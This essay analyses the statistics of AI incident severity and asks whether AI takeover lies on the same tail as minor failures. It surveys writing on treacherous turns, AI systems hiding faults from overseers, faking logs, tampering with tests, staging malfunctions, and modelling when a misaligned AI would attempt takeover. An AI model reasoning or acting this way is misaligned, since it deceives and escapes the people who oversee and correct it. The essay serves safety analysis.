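# The severity of AI incidents and whether catastrophe lies on the same tail

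## What it means for catastrophe to lie on the same tail as small failures

AI systems can cause harm of very different sizes. In 2022 Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy, and only part of an air fare was at stake. Some experts warn that people could lose control of advanced AI systems whose goals diverge from what their operators intend, and that these systems could take over, gaining irreversible power over humanity's future. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), brings up both in one discussion of how large AI losses might become.

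Suppose someone records every failure like the chatbot's for ten years and sorts them by severity. It isn't obvious whether that record is evidence about the chance of a takeover. Three views differ about the *tail* of the distribution, the part that holds its rare, large values. On the *one-process view*, the record is evidence about a takeover, because small failures and catastrophe have the same causes and lie on one continuous curve. On the *gap view*, few or no events will fall between minor mishaps and a takeover, so the record is evidence only about the mishaps. On the *threshold view*, which lies between these two, harm comes in all sizes up to some point, and beyond that point it escalates to the maximum.

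*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper by Perset and Aranda (2024), defines an AI *incident* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines a *hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, and includes *near misses*, which could have led to an incident, among hazards. A near miss causes no harm, so it can't be plotted by the size of its harm. Public collections often mix incidents and near misses. The AI Incident Database, for example, holds over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

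### Severity and its units

*Severity* is the size of the harm that one event causes. Deaths, money and people affected are natural units because they can be counted. Other harms are hard to count, and OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives damage to reputation as an example. Researchers rate these harms instead. For example, the MIT AI Incident Tracker rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026).

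The choice of unit can change which event counts as the worst. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) lists the Second World War as the war that killed the most people, about 73 million, but the Three Kingdoms conflict in third-century China killed the largest share of the world's population at the time, 19%. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman) uses battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the countries that fought. On that measure, the worst war between 1816 and 1980 was the one Paraguay and Bolivia fought from 1932 to 1935, at 382.4, compared with 141.5 and 106.3 for the two world wars.

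Severity ratings also make the tail hard to study, because a scale with only a few levels can't distinguish well among the most severe incidents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of self-driving incidents are rated "Negligible" or "Minor", so only the remaining 4% can provide information about large events. A top level with no upper limit also puts a bad accident in the same category as a global catastrophe.

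Someone also has to decide what counts as one event. At the peak of the deepfake episode involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, the system generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) rates the severity of a single image at perhaps 2 or 3 and the whole pattern at 4 or 5. The same episode can therefore be counted as many small incidents or one large one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that some entries in the AI Incident Database contain hundreds of instances of a harm and others only one. Historians of war have the same problem. Cirillo and Taleb point out that "the Mongol invasions" is a label for many conflicts over two centuries, and that any rule for splitting them, such as one event per 25 years, is arbitrary.

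### The severity curve

Take 1,000 invented incidents, each of which cost at least \$1,000. Of these, 182 cost \$10,000 or more, 33 cost \$100,000 or more, 6 cost \$1 million or more, and one cost \$10 million. The shares 18.2%, 3.3%, 0.6% and 0.1% are *exceedance probabilities*: the chance that an event is at least a given size. In symbols,

$$P(x) = \Pr(X \ge x),$$

where $X$ is the severity of an event. Plotted against size, $P(x)$ gives the *severity curve*. Newman prefers this plot to a histogram, which needs bins; the bins in the tail hold so few events that the right-hand end of the picture is mostly noise.

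On ordinary axes the curve is nearly useless. A page wide enough for the \$10 million event squeezes 967 of the 1,000 incidents into its leftmost hundredth. Logarithmic axes give every tenfold rise the same distance, whether from \$1,000 to \$10,000 or from \$1 million to \$10 million, and on them the invented incidents fall close to a straight line. A straight line on these axes is a *power law*:

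$$P(x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\mu} \quad \text{for } x \ge x_{\min}.$$

The *tail exponent* $\mu$ is the steepness of the line. Anywhere on the line, each tenfold rise in size divides the exceedance probability by $10^{\mu}$. The lower limit $x_{\min}$ is needed because, as *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) stresses, usually only the tail of a real quantity's distribution follows a power law.

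Many papers report a different exponent, $\alpha$, which belongs to the density $p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$, the relative frequency of events of about size $x$. To get from the density to the exceedance probability one integrates from $x$ upward, which raises the power by one. Hence

$$\mu = \alpha - 1.$$

Clauset and colleagues give 2 to 3 as the typical range for $\alpha$, which is 1 to 2 for $\mu$.

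For example, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) estimates the exponent from over 150 cyber events in insurance claims, each with several victim organisations. It measures size by a weighted count of victims and finds $\alpha = 1.74$, so $\mu = 0.74$. An event ten times larger is then $10^{0.74} \approx 5.5$ times rarer, and one a thousand times larger is $10^{3 \times 0.74} = 10^{2.22} \approx 166$ times rarer. The two exponents are easy to confuse. The paper prints $-1.74$ in this step, which would make the tenfold event 55 times rarer, but its answer of 5.5 comes from $-0.74$.

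The exponent also depends on the unit. If the cost of an event grows in proportion to the number of victims, $\mu$ is the same for both. If cost grows as the $k$-th power of the number of victims, the exponent for cost is $\mu/k$. For example, if cost grows as the square, a harm with $\mu = 1.5$ in people affected has $\mu = 0.75$ in dollars. A logarithmic unit changes the shape of the curve. Newman notes that the Richter magnitude of an earthquake is the logarithm of the largest motion the instrument recorded, so a power law in motion becomes an exponential in magnitude. A severity rating for AI incidents would likewise turn a power law in harm into an exponential if each level stood for ten times the harm of the level below.

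### Other shapes the tail can take

An *exponential* curve, $P(x) = e^{-\lambda (x - x_{\min})}$, falls by the same fraction each time size increases by a fixed amount, whereas a power law falls by the same fraction each time size is multiplied by a fixed factor. A curve is usually said to have a *heavy tail* if it falls more slowly than an exponential, so that rare large events can account for much of the total harm. Insurers care about this because they rely on many small losses averaging out, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that this fails once a single loss can dwarf all the others.

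The power law has two close rivals. A *lognormal* distribution is one whose logarithm is bell-shaped, as happens when many independent factors multiply together. Its density is

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x}\exp\left[-\frac{(\ln x - m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right],$$

with $m$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of $\ln x$ before any lower limit cuts the distribution off. On logarithmic axes this curve bends steadily downward, but when $\sigma$ is large the bend is so gentle that a short stretch passes for a straight line. A *power law with a cutoff* has the density

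$$p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}e^{-\lambda x}.$$

It keeps close to the power law while $x$ is well below $1/\lambda$ and collapses once $x$ is well above it.

The table compares these shapes. The power law has $\mu = 0.74$. The cutoff version has the same $\alpha$, with $1/\lambda$ at a thousand times the starting size. The lognormal has a spread of two powers of ten, and the comparison starts at the point in its tail where the first tenfold increase in size makes events 5.5 times rarer, as it does under the power law. The exponential is set to match that first step too.

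| Shape | 10 times larger | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 5.5 times rarer | 166 times rarer | about 27,500 times rarer |
| Lognormal | 5.5 times rarer | about 335 times rarer | about 970,000 times rarer |
| Power law with cutoff | 5.9 times rarer | about 1,350 times rarer | effectively never |
| Exponential | 5.5 times rarer | about $10^{82}$ times rarer | effectively never |

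Nobody could tell the top three rows apart from events that span a factor of ten, unless the sample were enormous. At a factor of a million the power law and the lognormal differ 35-fold, and the cutoff rules the event out. (Henderson and colleagues describe the lognormal as the fastest to fall of these three. Far enough out that is wrong, because the exponential term in the cutoff version eventually beats it.)

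A *mixture* is more awkward still, since it consists of two or more kinds of event, each with its own severity curve:

$$P(x) = (1-w)\,P_1(x) + w\,P_2(x),$$

where $w$ is the share of events that belong to the second kind. Let 999 events in 1,000 be ordinary failures with $\mu = 2$, and let one in 1,000 belong to a rarer kind with $\mu = 0.5$, both starting at size 1. Among events of size 10 or more, the rare kind makes up 3%. Among those of size 100 or more it is half, and at 1,000 or more it is 97%. An analyst whose records stop at size 10 would fit the ordinary failures well and would be almost entirely ignorant of the kind of event that supplies the disasters.

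### Infinite averages and the cap on harm

For a power law with $\mu$ above 1, the average severity is

$$E[X] = \frac{\mu}{\mu - 1}\,x_{\min}.$$

With $\mu = 1.5$, the average is three times the minimum size. As $\mu$ falls towards 1, the average grows without limit, and at $\mu = 1$ or below it is infinite. For example, when $\mu = 0.74$, events ten times larger are only 5.5 times rarer, so each tenfold band of sizes adds about 1.8 times as much to the average as the band below it, and the sum does not converge.

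Any real list of events has a finite average. Newman takes the distribution's infinite average to mean that the average of one list is not a reliable guide to the average of the next, because it depends on the largest event in the list. At $\mu = 0.74$, a list ten times longer typically has a largest event about 22 times larger.

Harm to people can't be infinite either, and wars show what follows from that. Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each. They report the tail as $\xi = 1/\mu$ and find it to be about 1.5, so $\mu$ is about 0.67 and the average looks infinite. But no war can kill more than everyone, which in 2015 meant 7.2 billion people. To respect that limit they stretch the scale with the function

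$$\varphi(Y) = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H - Y}{H - L}\right),$$

where $Y$ is the death toll, $L$ the smallest toll they consider and $H$ the world's population. The function leaves most wars almost where they were and sends a war that kills everyone to infinity. They fit the tail on the stretched scale, convert back, and get a finite average of 36.9 million deaths for conflicts above 145,000, after adjusting all tolls to the population of 2015. The plain average of the same conflicts is 17.7 million.

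A cap on harm makes the average finite, but when $\mu$ is below 1, the average depends heavily on where the cap is. Suppose $\mu = 0.74$ and any harm that would exceed the cap counts as equal to it. The average is then 20 times the minimum size with a cap at a thousand times the minimum, 137 times with a cap at a million times, and 839 times with a cap at a billion times. With $\mu = 1.5$, the average is about 3 times the minimum for all three caps. If AI harms had an exponent below 1, most of the expected harm would come from events near the maximum size, and a list of small failures gives no information about what that maximum is.

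### Three claims in one phrase

"Catastrophe lies on the same tail as small failures" can mean that the largest events fit the same curve as the small ones, that large and small events have the same causes, or that small events come first and give warning. Each can be true without the others, though they are easy to confuse. If the curve holds, an analyst can estimate the odds of catastrophe from a list of mishaps. If the causes are the same, engineers who fix the causes of mishaps also lower the odds of catastrophe, even if nobody can say by how much. If small events come first, people have time to act.

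A single curve can fit the severity of wars even if the wars don't share one set of causes. Cirillo and Taleb fit a single tail to conflicts across two millennia, but they say they do not assume that a single process produced them. They question how the An Lushan rebellion in China in 755 could depend on the Arab siege of Constantinople in 717. The timing of the very destructive wars of the last five or six centuries is consistent with random accidents, in which case the time since the last one does not help predict the next. Extrapolating from such a curve is also less reliable than it would be with one set of causes, because the next century's mix of causes may not resemble the last.

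Small and large earthquakes both come from rock slipping along faults, and Newman counts the Californian record among his power laws, yet large quakes still come with almost no warning. *Can you predict earthquakes?*, from the United States Geological Survey (USGS), states that no scientist has ever predicted a major one. USGS puts the chance that a quake is followed by a larger one nearby within a week at about 5%, so treating every quake as a warning of a larger one would be wrong about 19 times in 20. According to USGS, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck Japan two days before the magnitude 9.1 earthquake of 2011, and seismologists called it the mainshock until the larger one struck.

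Small and large events can have the same causes even when a curve fitted to the small ones fails to predict the large ones. Newman plots the sizes of wildfires on US federal land from 1986 to 1996, which span six orders of magnitude. The plot bends away from a straight line, perhaps because the sizes follow a power law with a cutoff. Large fires start much as small ones do, with a spark in dry fuel, but extending the straight part of the curve would overestimate the number of enormous fires. A small fire in one forest also doesn't warn of a large one in another.

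Warning without the other two is harder to find, and the clearest example is invented. A cigarette sets fire to a waste bin in a theatre, and the staff who put it out discover that the emergency exit doesn't open. A year later, faulty wiring sets fire to the stage. The bin fire was a warning, though the two fires started from different causes and no one would fit a single severity curve to them. The jammed exit could reasonably be counted among the causes of any deaths in the second fire, however. A small event that gives useful warning usually shares at least a weakness with the large one, which is why safety researchers look for *precursors*, smaller events that share causes with a later, larger one and could have warned of it.

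## The view that small AI failures and catastrophe come from one process

Paul Christiano (2019) set out much of the case for the one-process view in *What failure looks like*. In his account, catastrophe begins with ordinary failures, and he doubts the usual picture in which one malicious system catches its makers by surprise. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, but over time these diverge from the goals people care about. For example, a police force can reduce complaints by suppressing them, and a company can raise its profits by manipulating customers. For a while people notice such problems and correct the measures, but eventually the systems become too complex for people to understand.

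Training can also produce systems that seek influence for themselves, because scoring well in training helps them gain it. Such a system usually makes itself useful, but occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources when officials try to shut it down. Christiano sees no clear line between a system whose measure has broken down completely and one that isn't pursuing the measure at all.

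Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, described a progression of such failures in which each step defeats a more thorough check than the one before, and the motive is always a high score. A system that training rewards for good results can flatter the people who judge it, write code that interferes with their tests, or create false logs that hide its errors. It can take control of a server so that nobody can work out afterwards what happened. At the far end, AI systems together disempower humanity, so that nobody can ever lower their scores. Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put the probability of outcomes of this kind in the tens of percent, short of very likely.

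In 2020, Christiano responded to Daniel Kokotajlo's argument that only a narrow range of ability separates systems too weak to frighten anyone from systems too capable to fail at takeover. Christiano expected that, along the way, AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers would desert. He thought such events would be rare relative to the number of systems in use, but that periodic high-profile cases would convince most people the problem was serious. He found the narrow range plausible if the system has to seize a country, but implausible if it only has to kill many people or scare those who hear about it. He put a 10–20% probability on the case in which AI systems all want to take over the world, so that the only frightening event anyone could witness is a failed attempt.

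### Why failures should come in every size

Companies deploy many AI systems, trained in different ways for different jobs, and these go wrong in different ways. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists obsessions, flattery, laziness, deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours that developers have already seen. He rejects the assumption that an AI system must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He expects some strange behaviours to be coherent and persistent, and some to be destructive, first to individuals on a small scale and later perhaps to humanity as a whole. If he is right, there is no reason to expect every dangerous system to wait for the same opportunity to cause harm.

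Uneven skills make partial failures more likely. AI systems are far better at some tasks than at others, and a takeover would require many skills at once, such as breaking into computers, moving money, persuading people and anticipating a shutdown. Suppose an attempt needs five skills and a system has an even chance of having each one. If the chances are independent, the system has all five in 3% of cases and none in another 3%. In the remaining 94%, it has some but not all of the skills, and could do damage without succeeding. If the skills always came together, there would be no partial cases. The strength of this argument therefore depends on how uneven AI systems' skills remain as they improve.

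A system that knew which skill it lacked could wait, so the argument also depends on imperfect self-knowledge. A system may overestimate its abilities or misunderstand an obstacle it has never met. Waiting is also risky for the system, because developers often retrain and replace their systems. A system that expects its goals to change in the next round of training might act early even if it is unlikely to succeed.

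Finally, the stakes differ between deployments and are rising. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, describes the failures of current systems as "bounded misalignment". A system may follow an instruction literally and miss its point, or break limits any user would have wanted in order to complete a task. The term excludes systems that pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. The author thinks even bounded misalignment could cause extreme harm once AI systems work in higher-stakes settings, such as developing their own successors.

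To see how these parts combine, suppose (with invented numbers) that 100,000 deployments each have \$10,000 at stake, 10,000 have \$1 million and 1,000 have \$100 million. In each group, 1% of deployments fail. In 90% of failures, someone stops the system after it has lost 1% of what is at stake. In 9%, someone stops it after it has lost 10%, and in the remaining 1%, nobody stops it and everything at stake is lost. The table compares the expected number of incidents with the number expected if every failure lost everything at stake.

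| Loss | Most failures stop partway | Every failure runs to completion |
|---|---|---|
| \$100 | 900 | 0 |
| \$1,000 | 90 | 0 |
| \$10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| \$100,000 | 9 | 0 |
| \$1 million | 10 | 100 |
| \$10 million | 0.9 | 0 |
| \$100 million | 0.1 | 10 |

The stakes come in only three sizes, each a hundred times the one below, but partial failures produce losses at the levels in between. If the stakes rise tenfold and nothing else changes, every incident moves up one level, so the ten losses of \$1 million become losses of \$10 million.

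This mechanism supports a continuous curve but not necessarily a power law, since it could also produce a lognormal. Even if the mechanism is right, it gives no reliable way to extend the curve from losses of \$10,000 to the end of human control. The example also assumes that people are as likely to stop a failure early when \$100 million is at stake as when \$10,000 is. On the threshold view, that stops being true at some point.

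### Where takeover fits

Christiano holds that small failures and catastrophe share causes, but his account of takeover gives little reason to think that one could estimate the odds of catastrophe by extrapolating from small failures. In the world he imagines, a single misbehaving system is usually not a disaster, because other AI systems oppose it or report it to humans. The danger is that many fail together. In the 2023 talk he compares this to a revolt, in which each system behaves while it expects the others to behave and has a reason to join once it expects enough of them to join. In *What failure looks like* he expects a "rapid phase transition" to a much worse situation, perhaps through a cascade of automation failures during a war or a serious cyberattack.

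The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) about its report on loss of control borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." Mariami Tkeshelashvili, a co-author of the report, says that a system might first withhold information, then actively mislead people, then act against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. She says some of these behaviours already occur in products, where people often dismiss them as glitches. The report has five levels of severity, and the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. The gradual progression fits the one-process view, but the step at which reversal starts to fail is closer to the threshold view.

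Some catastrophes would not appear on a severity curve. In the first part of Christiano's story, people lose influence over their future without a single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. The *Windows on Theory* essay offers the guess that if the arrival of AI with human-level abilities ends badly, the most likely reason is a "hot mess" of many problems. Safety incidents, job losses, distrust and tension between countries could each fall short of catastrophe and still combine into one. Small failures would then help cause the catastrophe, but a list of incidents ranked by severity would show none worse than moderate.

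### What the record should look like if the view is right

If small and large failures come from one process, middling incidents should appear before large ones. Suppose a large event is at least a thousand times the size of the smallest middling event. With the exponent of 0.74 from the cyber insurance claims, about one in 166 events of middling size or larger is then large. If these events arrive in random order, the chance that the first is middling is over 99%, but there is still about a 10% chance that at least one of the first 17 is large.

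The largest incident on record should also keep getting larger. This happens to some extent even if nothing changes, because a longer list tends to have a larger maximum. If ten years have equal numbers of incidents and the odds stay the same, about three of those years will set a new record on average, counting the first. Rising stakes should produce more records than that, but so would a rise in the number of incidents, so a growing maximum is a sign of rising stakes only after correcting for the number of incidents. If the record stayed flat for years while companies gave AI systems more responsibility, that would be some evidence against the one-process view.

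If small AI failures and catastrophes come from one process, the same causes should also appear in incidents of different sizes. The view would gain support if a coding assistant deleted a customer's files because it pushed too hard to finish a task, and years later the same tendency brought down a payment network. A very large accident whose cause had never appeared in any smaller incident would be evidence against it. The incidents that AI agents caused in 2026 are an early opportunity to look for shared causes.

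The prediction that causes will recur matters most to engineers, but it is the easiest to confirm by accident, because a category as broad as "the system misunderstood its instructions" would fit almost any failure. The predicted order of events is harder to fudge, but it can't be confirmed until a large event has happened.

### Fixing visible failures may leave the hidden ones

The one-process view is attractive in practice because it lets developers learn as they go. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company used to expect AI to become world-changing in one discontinuous moment, and at first held back its GPT-2 model partly for that reason. The company now sees the first human-level AI as one point along a series of systems, and aims to make each system safe by learning from the one before. This approach works only if the lessons from small failures apply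 to large ones.

Christiano wrote in 2019 that if people do well at "nipping small failures in the bud", they may get no medium-sized warning shots. In 2020 he thought it much more likely that people would gradually eliminate other failures and be left with the patient, treacherous ones than that AIs would uniformly seek power. He wrote that whether this counts as a warning depends on how willing people are to generalize from what they have already seen.

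Christiano's 2023 talk explains how training could do this. Suppose an AI system wrecks a server and its developers give that behaviour a low score. Training might teach the system not to wreck servers, or to prevent anyone from discovering the damage and lowering the score, because both policies avoid the penalty. Christiano finds it very unclear which one training would produce, so he thinks it fairly likely that people will not see failures grow steadily from small to large. Once a system understands that people respond to bad behaviour with tighter checks, a bad act too small to succeed is a mistake from its point of view. If developers simply trained against even a very large failure, a system might learn that a bad act has to be bigger to succeed.

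Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, tells this as a story. AI systems fake data to make their research look better, steal money through security holes, and manipulate the people who train them. Companies train them to stop, and incidents fall sharply. An optimist at one company shows a colleague the chart and projects that a large enough model would never cause an incident. The colleague replies that the systems may only be getting better at avoiding discovery. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his drug use so well that he seemed unusually clean.

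To see how misleading such a chart could be, suppose a company's AI systems contain 990 faults that each have a 50% chance of causing a visible incident in any month, and 10 that each have a 1% chance. Engineers see about 495 incidents in the first month, and they remove every fault that causes one. The table shows the results after a year under three assumptions about what a fix does.

| What a fix does | Patient faults after a year | Incidents in the next month |
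|---|---|---|
| Removes only the fault that showed itself | 8.9 | 0.21 |
| Turns one careless fault in 50 into a patient one | 26.8 | 0.39 |
| Also removes a fifth of the patient faults each month | 0.6 | 0.13 |

The number of incidents falls more than a thousandfold in every row, but the patient faults nearly triple in one row and almost disappear in another. The company could not learn which row was true from a few more months of records, because it would probably see at most two incidents in any of them. If the patient faults are the ones that could lead to catastrophe, the middle row describes a gap that the engineers created by learning from small failures.

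Holders of the one-process view can reply that fixes generalize, as in the bottom row. If the careless and patient faults have a common cause, such as training that rewards the appearance of success, then removing that cause deals with both. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that covers whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI says that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

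That result comes from the company whose model failed, and safer behaviour in real use means fewer visible failures, which would be expected under all three rows of the table. The result is good evidence that fixes carry over from tests to ordinary work, but much weaker evidence that they remove faults a system would hide.

The *Windows on Theory* essay offers a different defence, which is that there may be few long-hidden faults to leave behind. If misalignment is bounded, an AI system that monitors another will not conspire with it, so more monitoring catches more failures. The author notes that current models can already carry out long plans, including one whose summarized reasoning on a mathematical conjecture ran to 125 pages, but he sees no sign that they pursue hidden goals. He admits that capable schemers might escape detection and that tests for scheming will get harder as models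 improve. He therefore proposes monitoring models throughout training, so that developers can try to catch scheming while the models are still bad at it. This seems reasonable, but it depends on models going through a period when they scheme clumsily enough for someone to notice. Amodei warns that dangerous traits could arise in training and stay hidden during tests and small-scale use, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

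Warnings might also come from laboratories. Christiano expects that if these problems are real, researchers will probably get clear experimental evidence of them in advance, though people will need some imagination to connect a laboratory result with a disaster. An experiment that planted a dormant fault in a model and tested whether ordinary fixes removed it would help decide between the rows of the table. Since such an experiment need not harm anyone, its result would never appear on a severity curve. People could therefore have good warning of a catastrophe even if the record contained no incidents just below it in severity.

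## The view that a gap separates mishaps from takeover

Engineers can create a gap by accident if they remove the failures they see and miss the ones that stay hidden until later. On the gap view, a capable AI system would create one deliberately if it had a goal its operators would never allow and expected them to retrain it if they found out. Misbehavior too minor to free it from their control would gain it little and could expose the goal, so it would behave well until it could take over successfully.

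### The treacherous turn

The best-known version of this idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the passage also appears separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Bostrom imagines years in which AI drives trucks and flies military drones, mostly well, but occasionally a truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude, with data to support them, that smarter AI is safer. Some researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, find its behaviour more reassuring as its intelligence increases, and release it, with disastrous results.

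Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. While an AI is weak it cooperates, increasingly so as it gets smarter, and once it is strong enough it strikes without warning. The accident statistics in his story are accurate, but they come from systems that made fewer errors as they became more intelligent. Greater intelligence also gives the last system a better chance of defeating its makers. An analyst who estimated the danger from the trucks and drones would have become more confident every year that AI was safe.

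Bostrom warns against interpreting the idea too narrowly, and some of his variants would be even harder to detect. An AI that expects its makers to give its successor a similar goal may not care about its own survival. It could deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it learn a false lesson and trust the next system more. An incident record could then include a malfunction that the AI had staged. In another variant, the AI is not deceiving anyone at first, so a test would find no hidden plan. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and it does this by being helpful and earning money until it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

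### The narrow range between harmless and unstoppable

Bostrom's story barely covers systems that could do frightening damage but couldn't yet take over. In 2020, Kokotajlo gave reasons to think such systems would rarely reveal themselves. He was looking for plausible *warning shots*, AI failures serious enough to alarm people but not so serious that they prevent a response. His example was a system about as smart as a very smart politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but gets no further than North Korea before people stop it.

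He thought scenarios like this were not very plausible, because the range of capability between harmless and unstoppable is narrow, and a system within it would probably realize it could still be stopped and wait. The gap view doesn't depend on both arguments. If systems in that range wait, AI could spend years there without a serious incident, even if the range is wide.

The claim of narrowness is the weaker of the two. Human history supports Christiano's objection that frightening people takes far less ability than seizing a country. Embezzlers, terrorists and warlords have no prospect of ruling the world, but they do visible harm without waiting for one.

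Defenders of the gap view can reply that most human criminals want things a modest crime can provide, such as money to spend. An AI that wants to reshape the world gains little from a theft if its developers respond by shutting it down. People also grow old, which limits how long they can wait. This reply seems right for an AI with vast, long-term goals, but it doesn't cover one that wants something modest or immediate. Kokotajlo accepted that an AI might achieve a short-term goal before anyone noticed and not mind being shut down afterwards.

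The warning shot he found most plausible was a failed takeover attempt by an AI with little to gain by waiting. Such an AI might try with only a 1% chance of success and get part of the way before failing. He put the probability of something like this at about 5%.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a more moderate version of the argument. If misaligned power-seeking is a real problem, Carlsmith expects people to see and correct some of it in comparatively weak systems, which are worse at anticipating correction. He expects fewer warning shots as systems become more capable, because capable systems are better at forecasting what people will detect. He expects this decline whether or not developers have solved the underlying problem.

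In a footnote, Carlsmith says the period of open misbehaviour "could be quite short, or even non-existent," because the awareness that lets an AI see the benefits of power may be closely related to the awareness that lets it avoid the consequences of discovery. The second could then follow soon after the first.

### How many failures to expect before a success

A small model makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose an AI attempts a takeover only when its chance of success, $p$, reaches some bar. If all attempts take place at the bar, then

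$$\frac{\text{failed attempts}}{\text{successful attempts}} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The gap view requires a high bar. With a bar of 0.9, there are about 0.11 failures for each success, so the first attempt anyone sees will probably succeed. With a bar of 0.5, there is one failure for each success, and with a bar of 0.01 there are 99.

The level of the bar depends on what an AI gains and loses by waiting. Take an AI that cares only about winning and loses everything if it fails. Waiting improves its chances, but its developers may replace it with a system that has different goals, or a rival may take over first. It may also value a distant success less than an early one. Let $h$ be the combined monthly rate of these losses, and let the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, grow at a steady monthly rate $k$. The chance $p$ then grows by a fraction $k(1-p)$ per month. Waiting pays as long as this exceeds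 $h$, so the AI attempts a takeover at

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{h}{k}.$$

The table uses $k = 10\%$ a month, which means that the odds double about every seven months.

| Monthly cost of waiting ($h$) | Chance of success at which the AI acts | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 9% | 0.10 | 9 |
| 9.9% | 0.01 | 99 |
| 10% or more | acts at once, whatever its chances | depends on its chances |

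If an AI loses little by waiting compared with how fast its odds of a successful takeover are improving, it has more reason to wait until those odds are high before making an attempt. Rapid progress therefore favours the gap view.

An AI that expects to be retrained will act at a lower chance of success. If a developer replaces its systems every 20 months on average, this adds about 5 percentage points to the AI's expected loss from each month of waiting. An AI that would have waited for a 90% chance of success now acts at 40%, which means 1.5 failures per success. This assumes that the replacement has different goals. In Bostrom's variant, the successor inherits a similar goal, so the AI loses nothing by being replaced and still waits for a 90% chance.

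Rivals also give an AI reason to hurry. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a single company dominates the American AI race. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project noted that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and imagined a leader with two strong competitors only one month behind. An AI in the leader's position that waited even a few months could lose its chance to take over if the competitors' systems had different goals.

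Impatience can also stop an AI from attempting a takeover at all. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a reward $r$ at each step until people shut it down. The AI multiplies the value of each further step by $\gamma$, so a higher $\gamma$ means more patience. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about $50r$ and takeover is worth $99r$ minus any losses from the takeover. The AI therefore attempts a takeover unless those losses would exceed about $49r$.

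Saklakov assumes that takeover attempts always succeed, so the model can't produce a failed one. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, and that trying has no other downside. The AI then needs a chance of success of at least $50/99$, or about 0.51, for an attempt to be worthwhile. This threshold rises to 0.92 if the chance of shutdown is 0.1% per step, and falls to 0.09 if the chance is 10%. But with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a 1% chance of shutdown, cooperation is worth about $2r$ and even a takeover that is sure to succeed is worth only $r$, so the AI never tries. An impatient AI therefore has little reason to risk a takeover if its ordinary work already gets it what it wants, though it may gamble early if it can get that only by winning.

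The most serious objection is that AI systems may misjudge their own ability. An AI can compare only its *estimate* of $p$ with the bar. If it waits until it estimates a 90% chance but overestimates its odds tenfold, its real chance is 47%, with 1.1 failures per success. If it overestimates them a hundredfold, its real chance is 8%, with 11 failures per success. Mistakes of this size are easy to imagine, since no AI can practise taking over the world and learn from the results.

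The problem gets worse with many systems, because the most overconfident one is likely to act first. If one system in 50 overestimates its odds a hundredfold, and 100 systems make their estimates independently, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. People would then get a warning even if the other 99 waited.

In a discussion later in 2020, Kokotajlo replied that three abilities matter: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one can take over. If AI systems develop the last two before the first, they will judge their chances well enough to avoid trying too early. This is coherent, but he gave little reason to expect that order. An AI might become very good at hacking and persuasion while remaining a poor judge of how governments would respond.

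### Copies that share one disposition

The figure of 87% assumes 100 independent judgements. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems will probably be much alike. Training one costs far more than running it, so its developer can run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to license one than to train their own. Competitors that do train their own will tend to imitate a method that has already worked. Hubinger therefore expected advanced systems to be either all aligned to about the same degree or all misaligned.

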